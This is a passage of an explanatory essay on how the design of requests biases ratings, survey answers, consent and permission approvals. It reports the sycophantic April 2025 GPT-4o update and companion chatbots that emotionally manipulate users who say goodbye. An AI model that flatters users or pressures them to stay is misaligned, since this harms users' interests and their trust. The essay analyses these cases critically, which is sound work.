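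They can also point out that an assumption may be reasonable even if choices can't test it. Bernheim and colleagues make assumptions too, including that the seven ratings capture what matters and that only a person's mental states affect their welfare. Someone who cares whether the hospital gets its money, and not just about how they will feel, might reject the second. The assumption that opting out is neutral seems much safer for some requests than for others. Few people are likely to feel guilty about blocking a cookie banner, so the price of a blocker may be a good measure of the nuisance.

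Prices may still be useful for ranking requests. In the table, the opt-out choices put the three games in the same order as the feelings did. But the gap between the best game and the worst was only 29 cents based on the choices, compared with $1.13 based on the feelings. A charity could use prices to guess which of its appeals people like least, but not to calculate how much better off they would be with a different one. Three games are too few to show that prices generally give the right order.

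For a learner that sees only choices, the consequences depend on how it uses the price. If it is predicting who will use an opt-out switch, the price is what it needs, since guilt about opting out affects the prediction and the decision in the same way. If it is deciding whether to offer a switch, it can leave the choice to each person, although the switch may make those who don't use it feel worse.

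The price is much less reliable when the learner decides for people, for example by donating automatically or by sending a prompt because its benefits seem to exceed its harm. Suppose a prompt raises $2.50 for charity on average and people would pay $2 to avoid it, so the learner sends it. If opting out makes people feel $1 worth of guilt, and having the option to opt out doesn't affect them when they don't use it, the prompt does $3 worth of harm, which is more than it raises. More observations of the same people would make the learner more certain of the $2 but wouldn't move its estimate closer to $3. Koszegi and Rabin argue that choices become informative about welfare again when researchers combine them with further assumptions or with other data, such as reports of happiness.

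## Do requests for feedback change the feedback collected?

Reports of happiness can supply information that choices leave out, but someone has to ask for them, and asking is itself a request. Some people will avoid it, and some who answer will say whatever is easiest. Ratings are therefore subject to both non-response bias, because the people who answer differ from those who don't, and answer distortion, because being asked changes what people say.

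### How the two errors combine

Suppose an app has 50 satisfied users and 50 dissatisfied ones, and a prompt asks them all whether they are happy with the app. Of the satisfied users, 40% answer, and all of them say yes. Of the dissatisfied users, 20% answer, and half of those say yes out of politeness.

| | Yes | No | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the app receives | 25 | 5 | 83% |
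| Answers it would receive if nobody were polite | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Answers it would receive if everyone responded, with the same politeness | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| Everyone's honest opinion | 50 | 50 | 50% |

A perfect correction for non-response would give 75%. That is closer to the truth than 83% but still 25 points too high, because giving more weight to the dissatisfied users who answered also gives more weight to their polite answers.

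The usual remedy for non-response is to press harder. The app could repeat the prompt or block the screen until the user responds, as many consent banners do. Suppose that 90% of the satisfied users and 80% of the dissatisfied ones now answer, but three-quarters of the dissatisfied users who answer say yes. The app collects 85 answers instead of 30, and 75 of them (88%) are yes. The estimate is now less accurate than before, even though the response rate has nearly tripled.

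Politeness could rise in this way because people who find criticism easy answer honestly from the start, so the extra answers that come from more insistent prompts are disproportionately from people who find it hard. A dissatisfied user can ignore the prompt, give an honest no or give a polite yes, and will choose whichever is least unpleasant. Suppose Vera rates the unpleasantness of these options as 1, 4 and 2, so she ignores the prompt. If the app becomes more insistent and the unpleasantness of ignoring it rises to 3, she gives a polite yes.

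Pressure can also bring in honest answers. Walt is as dissatisfied as Vera, but he is just busy. His dislike of ignoring the prompt is 1, of giving an honest no 2, and of giving a polite yes 3. If pressure makes ignoring the prompt worse for him than an honest no, he says no. Whether pressing harder helps depends on the mix of users like Vera and users like Walt. In this example, getting everyone to answer gives a more accurate figure than 83% only if fewer than two-thirds of the dissatisfied users are polite like Vera.

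### Who avoids a question about voting, and who lies

Researchers can measure answer distortion directly only if they know the truth from another source. That is rarely possible for satisfaction, but in the United States public records show whether a person voted. *Voting to Tell Others* (DellaVigna, List and colleagues, 2016) used these records in a door-to-door survey in towns around Chicago. Three of the four researchers had also run the earlier doorstep study of charitable giving, which had a similar design.

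In 2011, surveyors visited 13,197 households where, according to the records, either every registered voter had voted in the 2010 congressional election or none had. Some households got no flyer beforehand, some got one announcing a survey, and others got one that also said the survey would be about their participation in that election. Two other versions of the flyer had an opt-out box. The researchers also varied the length of the survey and whether it paid $10 or nothing.

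Naming the topic on the flyer reduced the share of non-voters who opened the door by 6 percentage points, or 20%, about as much as a $10 payment would have raised it. The share who completed the survey fell by 3 points, or a quarter. Households that had voted responded about equally to the plain flyers with and without the topic, so naming it left too many voters in the sample.

Surveyors who mentioned the topic only after someone had opened the door got essentially the same number of non-voters to take part. The researchers suggest that the flyer gave people time to think. The result also fits the doorstep model, since by then it is too late to avoid answering the door.

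Once people had agreed to the survey, only 5 of 1,738 skipped the question about voting, but 46% of the non-voters said they had voted.

To find out how much people cared about their answer when asked whether they had voted, the surveyors gave about half of the respondents a reason to say no. Saying no shortened the ten-minute survey by eight minutes. In the five-minute survey, it added one minute of questions and $5. False answers fell by 12 percentage points among non-voters and rose by 2.7 points among voters, though the rise could be chance.

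Faulty records could account for some of the apparent lies. Even with no incentive, about 12% of recorded voters said they had not voted, which may reflect mistakes in matching people to records. Similar mistakes could make some real voters look like non-voters. But real voters barely responded to the incentives, so most of the 12-point drop probably came from people who would otherwise have lied.

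Together, the two errors remove most of the honest answers from non-voters. Of every 100 non-voters who would complete a survey if the flyer didn't name its topic, about 25 drop out when it does. If the average lying rate applies to the other 75, about 35 say they voted and 40 admit that they didn't. Even a survey that everyone completed would overstate turnout. Turnout in the area was about 60%, so if every voter answered honestly and 46% of non-voters lied, the survey would put it at about 78%.

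The model behind the experiment extends the doorstep formula to people who can lie. For a non-voter,

value of being asked = max(value of admitting it, value of claiming to have voted − cost of lying).

The researchers estimate that admitting to not voting is worth −$10.70 to the average non-voter and that lying is worth −$12.10, including a cost of about $7.60 for telling the lie. Because these values are close, nearly half of non-voters lie. An observer who saw only that a person avoided the question could not tell which answer the person did not want to give.

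Even truthful voters preferred, on average, not to be asked. Registered Republican households were the exception. Their party had done well in the 2010 election, and they were more likely to open the door when the flyer mentioned voting, which suggests some pride. Democrats, who had lost Barack Obama's former Senate seat, were less likely to. A survey after a different election might therefore attract or repel different people.

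Non-voters might also have avoided the survey because they dislike talking about politics. DellaVigna and colleagues accept that this could explain who opened the door, but not the lies or why payments changed them. Allowing for this dislike in their model does not change their estimate of how much social image contributes to the value of voting.

Expecting a question may also change the behaviour it asks about. A few days before the 2010 election, the researchers left some households flyers saying they would return within three weeks of the election to ask about voting. Turnout was 1.3 points higher in these households than in others whose flyers only reminded them of the election, a difference of borderline statistical significance. When the researchers repeated this in 2012, the difference was 0.1 points. Any such effect is probably small, but it would add a further error to measurements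 of turnout. Comparing people's answers with voting records would not detect this error, because those people really did vote.

People have more at stake when a surveyor at their door asks about voting than when an app asks for a rating, because the surveyor is there in person and voting is a civic duty. Few people would pay $10 to avoid telling an app that they dislike it.

### Are people polite to computers?

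Most rating prompts come from software, and people may be polite to it even though it has no feelings to hurt. Someone whose teacher asks "Did you enjoy my class?" will usually give a kinder answer than they would give to another student. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether the same happens when a computer asks about its own performance, in *Are People Polite to Computers?*

In the first of two studies, 30 people did a task with a text-based computer and then evaluated it. Some answered questions on the same computer, some on another, identical one, and some on paper. People gave higher ratings when they answered on the computer they had worked with. The second study, also with 30 people, found the same with computers that used a voice.

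The ratings given to the same computer also varied less from person to person. Analysts usually take agreement among respondents as a sign of a reliable estimate, so here the most flattering ratings would also have looked the most precise.

However, Nass and colleagues had about ten people in each group, so their results needed repeating. *Media Equation Revisited* describes a version with 63 people, who talked for ten minutes with Max, an embodied conversational agent (an animated character that can hold a conversation). Max asked some of them to evaluate him, and the rest filled in a paper questionnaire, either facing Max or in another room. People rated Max more favourably when he asked the questions.

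However, FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to reproduce the finding of Nass and colleagues, a 2020 experiment by Leichtmann and Nitsch on whether people give socially desirable answers to robots, and it did not support their hypotheses. This was a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea in a different setting, so the original finding may have been a fluke, or people may treat robots differently from 1990s computers.

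People may also have become less likely to treat computers socially, as the Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) theory says they do. Heyselaar (2023) states her conclusion in her title, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect, while people aged 43 to 51 still do.

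If politeness varies with age, it can mislead a company that compares age groups. Suppose half of the younger users and half of the older ones are satisfied, and everyone answers the prompt. The younger users answer frankly, but half of the dissatisfied older users politely say they are satisfied. The company records 50% satisfaction among younger users and 75% among older users, and may conclude that it needs to do more for the younger ones. Collecting more answers would only make it more confident in that conclusion.

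These experiments used computers, an animated character and robots, so they are indirect evidence about AI assistants built on large language models. Assistants converse much more like people than the computers of 1999 did, which may encourage politeness, but people who use one every day may come to think of it as a tool.

### Preference questions in a video feed

*Compass* asked questions that were very easy to ignore, and users often did ignore them. It is a browser extension that adjusts the feed of short videos on YouTube Shorts. Users write down preferences, such as seeing more science facts or avoiding politics. The tool represents the meaning of each preference and each upcoming video as a list of numbers, then measures how similar the video is to the preference.

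If a video is a borderline match for a preference, the tool asks whether the user wants more like it. If the match is clear, the tool shows a small label that the user can open and correct. When the user likes or dislikes a video, the tool may suggest a new preference. It then searches for and "watches" suitable videos in the background to influence YouTube's recommendations, and it sometimes inserts videos directly into the feed.

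The researchers tested it with 15 people over 10 days, in up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight people used the full system, and the other seven used a version without prompts, in which they had to leave the feed to change a preference. The table lists what the eight did with the 506 prompts they saw.

| Prompt | Shown | Yes | No | Swiped past | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a borderline match | 104 | 19 | 16 | 67 | 2 |
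| Label on a clear match | 335 | 23 | 7 | 284 | 21 |
| Suggestion of a new preference | 67 | 18 | not offered | 15 | 34 |
| Total | 506 | 60 | 23 | 366 | 57 |

Overall, users swiped past 72% of the prompts, explicitly rejected 5%, and gave the tool usable feedback on 16%. In the voting survey, 99.7% of respondents answered the sensitive question. One would expect this difference if skipping a question is easy in a video feed and awkward on a doorstep. It does not show that the feed's users answered more honestly, because the researchers had no independent record of what those users thought.

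The suggestions of new preferences had no reject button. Users accepted 18, closed 34 and swiped past 15. A learner that counted only explicit answers would record unanimous approval, although users accepted only about a quarter of the suggestions. Counting every closed suggestion as dislike would also be wrong, since users may close one only to avoid the question.

The share of prompts that users rejected fell by about 3.2 percentage points per session. The researchers take this as a sign that the prompts were getting better at matching what people wanted. But users did not confirm noticeably more prompts over time, and the share they swiped past rose by an estimated 3.8 points per session, though this rise could be chance. The same pattern could appear if people got tired of correcting the tool. With data from only eight users, we can't distinguish these explanations.

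In the main result, 49.3% of the videos watched by people with the full system were ones they wanted to see, compared with 20.3% in the other group. Wanted videos also took up 58.7% of their viewing time, compared with 21.0%. A video counted as wanted if it matched at least one "see more" preference the user had active at the end of the session.

This definition depends partly on the prompts. The eight users created 80 preferences, and 18 came from suggestions in the feed. Suppose 20 of the 100 videos in a session are about dogs, and nobody has written a preference about dogs. The user likes one of them, and the tool suggests "dogs" as a preference. If the user accepts, all 20 videos count as wanted, including those watched before the suggestion appeared. The score rises by up to 20 points, though the videos are the same.

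This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The other 62 preferences did not come from in-feed suggestions, and the two groups created about the same number per person (10 and 10.6). The researchers also used the same classifier for both groups, and it relied on the names of preferences and ignored the example videos that users had labelled when prompted. Much of the gap is what the tool was built to produce, since it kept looking for videos that matched what users had written. The score shows that it found such videos, but not that users were glad to have watched them.

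Users' own reports are weaker evidence of that. People with the full system rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but neither difference was statistically significant. They did report feeling significantly more control over the feed.

These ratings may themselves suffer from answer distortion. The researchers recruited participants through personal connections and word of mouth, and paid them $80 each. Both groups rated the system's usability highly, at 84.1 and 83.2 out of 100, even though one person without the prompts had forgotten that it existed. People who know the researchers have an obvious reason to be polite, but this doesn't prove that anyone was, because a simple system can deserve a high rating and still be forgettable.

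### Thumbs and side-by-side comparisons

AI assistants typically collect feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and by asking users which of two replies is better. The buttons usually sit below a reply whether or not the user wants them, so they are easy to ignore and close to a silent option. A comparison is a request because it appears uninvited.

Non-response is therefore likely to be the larger problem for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, note that often fewer than a few percent of conversations receive any rating. They say that people rate a reply when it delights them or, far more often, when something has gone wrong. In one deployed system they cite, the raw ratings implied that 34% of answers were satisfactory, and the corrected figure was 83%. The corrected figure comes from an earlier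 publication about the same method, so it does not independently confirm that the correction works.

This bias is the opposite of the one in the example of 100 users, where satisfied people were more likely to respond. If a company uses both thumbs and pop-up surveys, one could make its assistant look worse than it is and the other better.

Counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cannot show how large the bias is. For example, if an assistant gives 1,000 replies and receives 10 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, all three explanations in the table fit those counts exactly.

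| Satisfactory replies | Share of these that get a thumbs-up | Share of the others that get a thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4% | 4% |
| 500 | 2% | 6% |
| 900 | 1.1% | 30% |

Morandi and Viswanathan show that the same ambiguity affects their statistical model. Their method groups conversations by topic, estimates the quality of replies within each topic, and weights each topic by its share of all conversations, so that topics with many complaints aren't overweighted. To resolve the ambiguity, the model also needs prior information about response rates, such as how often users give a thumbs-up and how much more often they give a thumbs-down.

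They tested the method on a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts, using GPT-4 scores in place of the true quality of each reply and simulating the biased ratings. As they strengthened the bias, the raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points, and their best method by 4 to 13. Without the extra information about response rates, every version of the model was off by 22 to 33 points.

The correction accounts only for who responds and assumes that every rating is honest. If some users give a thumbs-up just to be polite, an accurate correction for non-response would still overstate quality, as the 75% figure did in the earlier example. The simulated users never gave polite ratings, so the tests could not detect this error.

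Politeness should bias side-by-side comparisons less, because both replies come from the same assistant and choosing either is no ruder than choosing the other. Carelessness is the greater risk. If someone cannot skip the comparison, or finds skipping it harder than answering, the easiest response may be to click on a reply without reading either.

Random clicks weaken the evidence but don't reverse it. Suppose that 40% of users click at random, and that 70% of the rest, who read both replies, prefer A. Then A gets 62% of the votes. If the careless users always click on the first reply instead, A gets 82% when it appears first and 42% when it appears second, which still averages to 62% if the order is random. Giving suspect answers a lower β is reasonable in these cases.

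Careless users distort the votes more if they choose by something they can see at a glance, such as length. Suppose A is the shorter reply and the careless 40% always click the longer one, B. Then A gets only 42% of the votes, although 70% of the people who read both replies prefer it. Randomising the order doesn't help, because B is longer in either position, and a system trained on these votes will learn to write longer replies.

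No one seems to have published data on how often users of the major assistants click carelessly to clear a comparison or give a thumbs-up out of politeness, or an experiment that makes comparisons harder to skip for some users and measures the effect on their answers. The worked figures above show how large such errors could be, but nobody outside the companies can say how large they are.

### The over-agreeable version of GPT-4o

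The best-known case of user ratings contributing to a bad result is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

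OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also says that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable replies.

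User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. Before a release, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and compares their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the existing model. These tests suggested that people liked the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because of the positive results.

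The episode shows that a company can train and test a model on what users appear to like and still produce one that serves them badly. OpenAI's early assessment does not establish how much of the change came from the thumbs data, because the update had several parts. It is even weaker evidence about social pressure, because the ratings could have favoured agreeable replies for two different reasons.

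Users may have rated the replies honestly. People enjoy being told they are right, and a thumbs-up given in that moment accurately records that enjoyment, even if they would prefer frank advice on reflection. In that case the problem resembles temptation. OpenAI favours this kind of explanation in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it says it focused too much on short-term feedback.

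Alternatively, friendly replies may be harder to criticise. In the example of 100 users, 50 of them satisfied, a new version of the app might be no better but so warm that three-quarters of the dissatisfied users who answer say yes, instead of half. With the original response rates, approval would rise from 83% to 92%, although nobody would be happier with the app. A company that trained its system to raise approval would then be training it to make users uncomfortable about giving honest criticism.

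Comparing two versions guards against the effect of politeness only if people are equally polite to both. Suppose everyone answers and half of the dissatisfied users politely say they are satisfied. If satisfaction rises from 50% to 60%, the recorded figure rises from 75% to 80%, so the test understates the improvement but gets the direction right. The test becomes unreliable when the change being tested also affects how polite people are, as a change in an assistant's tone may.

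OpenAI does not describe how ChatGPT asked users for these ratings and comparisons or whether users could skip them, and it reports no test of whether the way of asking affected the answers. If users left thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings without being asked, pressure probably had little effect, and short-term liking is the simpler explanation.

OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to add an optional early testing phase for people who want to give feedback. Volunteers are under less pressure than users who meet an unexpected prompt, so their answers may be franker. But they may also differ from ordinary users, which would increase non-response bias. OpenAI also said that it would take its expert testers' judgement more seriously. Finding fault is part of a tester's job, so they risk little by reporting a problem. That may be one reason they noticed the problem when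 users' ratings did not show it, although they also had much more experience of how the model was supposed to behave.

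## Do requests for consent or permission record what people want?

People's answers to requests for consent or permission depend heavily on who asks and how easy the asker makes it to refuse, even though a yes, unlike a thumbs-up, lets someone search a phone, track a browser or run a command. Courts and regulators nevertheless often treat the answer as a record of what the person wanted.

### Handing over an unlocked phone

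In the United States, police can search someone without grounds for suspicion if that person voluntarily agrees. A judge may later have to decide whether someone who said yes felt free to say no. *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Sommers and Bohns, 2019) tested how well outsiders can judge this.

In the first study, students came to a university laboratory for what they thought was an ordinary experiment. An undergraduate experimenter in everyday clothes asked 103 of them to unlock their phones and hand them over. The experimenter would take the phones out of the room "to check for some things." Another 100 only imagined this request and predicted what would happen.

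All but three of the students who faced the request handed over their phones. More than half did so without hesitating, and only two expressed any unease. Among the students who only imagined the request, 28% thought they would comply, and 14% thought a reasonable person would. They also expected to feel freer to refuse than the students who faced it had felt (4.1 against 3.3 on a seven-point scale).

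The researchers assigned students to the two groups at random, so both groups probably cared equally about their privacy. A preference learner given only the first group's data would conclude that students are glad to have their phones searched. Under the logit rule with β = 1, a learner that assumes refusing has no disutility must assign saying yes a value of about +3.5, in arbitrary units, to explain 97% compliance. A 28% chance of saying yes implies a value of about −1. If the predictions show what students thought of the request itself, the disutility of refusing is the difference, about 4.5.

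This calculation is rough. The students who made predictions may have exaggerated how much they would mind, in which case refusing is less difficult than the calculation implies. They may also have allowed for some awkwardness in refusing, in which case it is more difficult.

Some students may have complied because they trusted the university or had nothing to hide. But in a second study, 17 of the people who had just handed over their phones said that a reasonable person would not have done so.

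The second study also tested an obvious remedy, telling people that they can refuse. Half of the participants were told that refusing would not affect their payment or their place in the study, and most of them believed it. Compliance was 83% with this notice and 90% without it. The difference could be due to chance, but with only about 50 people facing the request in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The notice also did not make people feel significantly freer to refuse. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons, not because they lack information.

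Observers also underestimate compliance outside the laboratory. Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search their cars over six months in 2006, and all but three agreed. When Sommers and Bohns asked 99 people online to guess what share had agreed, offering a dollar for a nearly exact answer, the average guess was about 65%. Drivers may also have agreed because refusing a police officer can seem dangerous.

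*Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024) extended the work to other kinds of search and other groups of people. People who faced the request again felt less free than forecasters expected to feel. They also reported more mindlessness than forecasters had predicted, so some may have complied without weighing the request.

The designers of a preference learner are in much the same position as the forecasters. They decide how much pressure to assume a request creates without having to answer it themselves, so they will probably underestimate how hard it is to refuse.

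### When refusing takes effort

Social pressure is probably weak when people respond to a cookie banner, because nobody is watching, but websites can get consent in other ways. *Cookiescanner* (2023), which describes a tool for checking consent notices, lists five strategies from an earlier analysis of manipulative design by Gray and colleagues. A designer can interrupt people (nagging), make refusing laborious (obstruction), hide information (sneaking), draw attention to one button over another (interface interference), or withhold a service until people act (forced action).

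The model of being asked can also include effort. Let c be the extra effort of refusing, on the same scale as s, the discomfort of refusing. A person then says yes whenever g, the value of saying yes, is greater than −(s + c). Someone with g = −2 will say yes if refusing is embarrassing (s = 3, c = 0) or tedious (s = 0, c = 3). The recorded answer is the same, but a more visible "reject" button would help only in the second case.

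Someone who clicks "accept" out of habit doesn't compare the options. They would accept regardless of the value of g, so their yes contains no information about what they want.

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz and colleagues (2019) varied the cookie notice on a German shopping website and recorded what 82,890 visitors did. Some visitors saw a checkbox for each purpose, such as analytics or marketing. Among those who accepted or declined everything, 83.55% accepted when the boxes were already ticked, compared with 0.16% when they were unticked.

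Most visitors seem to have submitted whatever was in front of them. If everyone who changed the boxes did so because they wanted to, the share who wanted all the cookies could be almost anywhere between those two figures. The same pattern appeared in about 3 million records from 2,000 sites, provided by Cookiebot, a company that supplies consent notices. Acceptance was 98.8% when the boxes were already ticked and 5.6% when they were not.

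The design also affected whether people answered at all. When Utz and colleagues put the notice in the bottom-left corner, 37.1% of visitors interacted with it, but only 2.9% did when it was a thin bar at the top. A website that compared the number of consents under the two designs would mostly measure how much the notice got in the way.

The researchers also asked visitors why they had clicked, and people could give several reasons. Of the 61 who had clicked, 44 said the notice annoyed them, 16 thought the site would not work otherwise, 13 clicked out of habit, and only 11 said they were protecting their privacy. Just 110 people completed the survey, so they may not be typical of all visitors.

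Mistaken beliefs about the options matter too. Of 94 people who described what would happen if they declined cookies, 28 expected to lose access to the site. Someone who believes this and clicks "accept" has shown only that they would rather be tracked than lose access, not that they want to be tracked.

### Removing the "reject" button

Nouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined consent notices on 680 popular British websites. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, refusing should be as easy as accepting. Half of the sites had no button for rejecting everything, and only 12.6% had one that took no more clicks than accepting.

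They then tested how this affects people's answers. Forty people in the United States installed a browser extension that added consent notices to websites during their ordinary browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing the purposes of data collection, the companies involved, or both on the first page lowered acceptance by about 9 to 20 points.

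People ignored 106 of the notices that left the page usable and only 28 of those that blocked it, but those who answered accepted about equally often with either kind. In this experiment, blocking the page got more answers without changing the proportion who accepted, although 40 people are too few to establish that it never does so.

Afterwards, the participants saw a summary of their choices and rated how well these matched their ideal settings. Nouwens and colleagues count 25 people whose choices did not match. This overstates the mismatch, because 11 of the 25 somewhat agreed that their choices matched and three were neutral. But the other 11 disagreed, and the most common complaint among the 25 was about the design of the notices. Most participants were young and had been to university, so they were probably better than average at finding a hidden setting.

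### Separating preferences from design

To infer what people want from their answers to a consent request, an observer has to know how much the request's design affected those answers. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) estimated this with a browser extension that showed its own cookie banners to 563 American adults. They first visited 20 assigned websites, then browsed normally for a week. The extension passed their choices on to the websites where it could, so the answers had real consequences.

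Each new website came with one of six banner designs, chosen at random. The neutral design gave equal emphasis to the buttons for settings, accepting and rejecting. During normal browsing, 61% accepted all cookies with this design, 14% rejected them, and 22% closed the banner without choosing. The table shows how the other designs changed these shares, in percentage points.

| Design | Accepted all | Rejected all | Closed the banner |
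|---|---|---|---|
| "Reject" hidden behind settings | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9 |
| "Accept" hidden behind settings | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |
| "Accept" at the top | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| "Accept" at the top, other buttons grey | +3.1 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| "Reject" at the top | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |

Hiding a button had much more effect than changing its colour or position. On the assigned websites, where people rejected cookies more often to begin with, hiding the "reject" button lowered the rejection rate by 17.8 percentage points from a baseline of 24%.

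A closed cookie banner reveals little about what people want. When the "accept" button was hidden, acceptance fell by 43 points, but most of the people who no longer accepted closed the banner rather than rejecting cookies.

Farronato and colleagues use these differences to separate preferences from the effort of finding a button. In their model, accepting cookies is worth θ, which can be negative, and rejecting them is worth 0. If the banner hides the "reject" button, rejecting is worth −C, where C is the effort of opening the settings page. The model assumes that people choose by the logit rule, so the researchers can estimate θ from people's choices when both buttons are visible, and C from how those choices change when one button is hidden.

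The model also allows for different kinds of users. It estimates that 45% value accepting highly (θ = 2.66), 37% value it moderately (θ = 1.21), and 18% strongly dislike it (θ = −4.96). The estimated burden of opening the settings page is between about 1.7 and 2.9, large enough to change many answers.

For the middle group, C is 1.66. If we consider only accepting and rejecting, and ignore the small effect of button order, 77% of this group would accept when both buttons were visible. Hiding the "reject" button would lower the value of rejecting to −1.66 and raise acceptance to 95%. A learner that didn't account for the hidden button would infer that accepting is worth about 2.87, more than twice its true value. C lowers the value of rejecting here, just as s lowers the value of refusing on a doorstep.

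This method works because the researchers could vary the design and compare people's answers. Anything that affects answers equally under every design still counts as preference. If people accept out of habit or because they think the website will break otherwise, the model counts this as liking cookies. When participants explained why they had accepted, 39% mentioned trust in the website, 22% convenience, and 18% making the site work properly.

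The participants had also agreed to install software that recorded their browsing, and people who strongly object to tracking would probably have refused. So the true share of Americans who would accept cookies on a neutral banner may be lower than 61%.

American websites usually treat closing a cookie banner as acceptance. In the survey, only 22% of participants believed it meant that, while 52% believed it meant rejecting cookies and the rest were unsure. With the neutral design, 61% of visitors accepted and 22% closed the banner, so these websites would record 83% as accepting. If the people who closed it held the same beliefs as participants overall, only about 66% intended to accept.

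### Fewer requests

Better banners would improve people's answers, but people would still have to answer repeatedly. Participants spent about seven seconds on each banner and visited about 53 websites a week. Farronato and colleagues estimate that if every site had a banner, the time spent on them would be worth about $4 a week to each person.

They compared several policies using the estimated preferences. Among those that require an answer on each website, the best shows every option clearly and treats a closed banner as acceptance. It would be worth about 60 cents a week more to each user than current American practice. Replacing the banners with a single browser setting would be worth $3.70 a week more than the best banner would be if users knew what closing it does. Most of the gain is saved time. The calculation ignores any effect of one person's data on other people.

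A single setting might also record preferences better, since people could decide once and with more attention. They would lose some ability to treat websites differently, but perhaps not much. Only 31% of participants varied their answers between websites when the design stayed neutral, compared with 69% when the designs varied.

People who could see a banner every 10 minutes made about the same choices as those who could see one at most every hour. But over the week, people became more likely to close banners without choosing, and by the third day the model estimates that closing a banner was more attractive than rejecting cookies. The later answers are therefore weaker evidence of what people want, even though the same people were answering the same question.

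Farronato and colleagues describe the EU's Digital Services Act as banning manipulative designs. Such a ban makes each request fairer but doesn't reduce the number of requests. A browser setting reduces the number only if websites have to obey it. Mozilla has already added such a setting to its browser, and California's privacy law supports the approach. Nouwens and colleagues reported in 2020 that advertising technology companies were lobbying to stop a proposed European electronic privacy regulation from making browser settings legally binding.

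### Consent to training on chats

An AI company that asks chatbot users whether it may train models on their conversations faces the same problems of interpretation. Suppose 1,000 users see a switch that is already on, and 100 of them turn it off. Another 500 would rather not share their chats but don't notice the switch or don't bother to change it, and 400 are happy to share. The company records 90% consent. If the switch had started off and only 150 of the willing users had turned it on, the company would have recorded 15%, although 40% of users were happy to share in both cases.

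The answers also determine whose conversations the company can learn from. With the switch off by default, the company would learn only from the 150 people willing enough to turn it on. If they were unusually enthusiastic about AI, the training data would overrepresent their tastes. Starting with the switch on would give a broader sample and better data about users in general, but more than half of the people in that sample would have preferred not to share.

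### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf, may ask for permission many times in one session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported an earlier figure of 93%, also from Anthropic. Anthropic argues in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that constant requests lead to "approval fatigue," in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

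The rate at which users approve commands cannot by itself show whether they catch the dangerous ones, because most commands are harmless. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous and users approve 97% of the harmless ones. The overall approval rate would be 96.9% if they rejected every dangerous command and 97.0% if they approved them all.

A better test is to show people commands that are known to be dangerous. A blog post by Hyrax reports the results of such a test, which Anthropic used to compare people with an automatic classifier. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 89%. The share that testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

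The decline is good evidence of fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason for the approvals, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. They may not have recognised the danger, or may have assumed that the agent was competent. They may also have been less careful than people protecting their own computers. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the weakness of human review, since it was replacing much of that review with the classifier.

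These figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly an approval indicates that a command is harmless. Suppose testers approve 98% of harmless commands. An approval is then only about 1.13 times as likely for a harmless command as for a dangerous one (0.98/0.864), and after 50 requests the ratio falls to about 1.03. A refusal is about seven times as likely for a dangerous command as for a harmless one (0.136/0.02). A system that learns from these answers should therefore give refusals much more weight, even though they are rare.

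According to the same post, users reject the agent's plans 39% of the time. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual commands by reflex. This is plausible, but plans also contain more to disagree with, and users may reject a plan to ask for changes. Either way, approval is better evidence that the user likes a plan than that they like a command, because users reject plans often enough to show that they consider refusing.

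Some users avoid the requests by choosing a setting that skips every permission check. Anthropic describes this as one way people escape approval fatigue. Many of these users may just find the interruptions tiresome, as Omar does with donation prompts, but a learner might infer instead that they trust the agent with anything. Their earlier approvals would not show which is true, because a user who trusted the agent and a user who had stopped reading the requests would both have approved nearly all of them.

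### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps are chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants, and some of them press users to stay when they try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes contained some form of emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, had no manipulative replies in 200 conversations.

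To measure the effect on people, the researchers then analyzed data from 1,161 participants. Each talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye when told to, and got one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to 10 more minutes.

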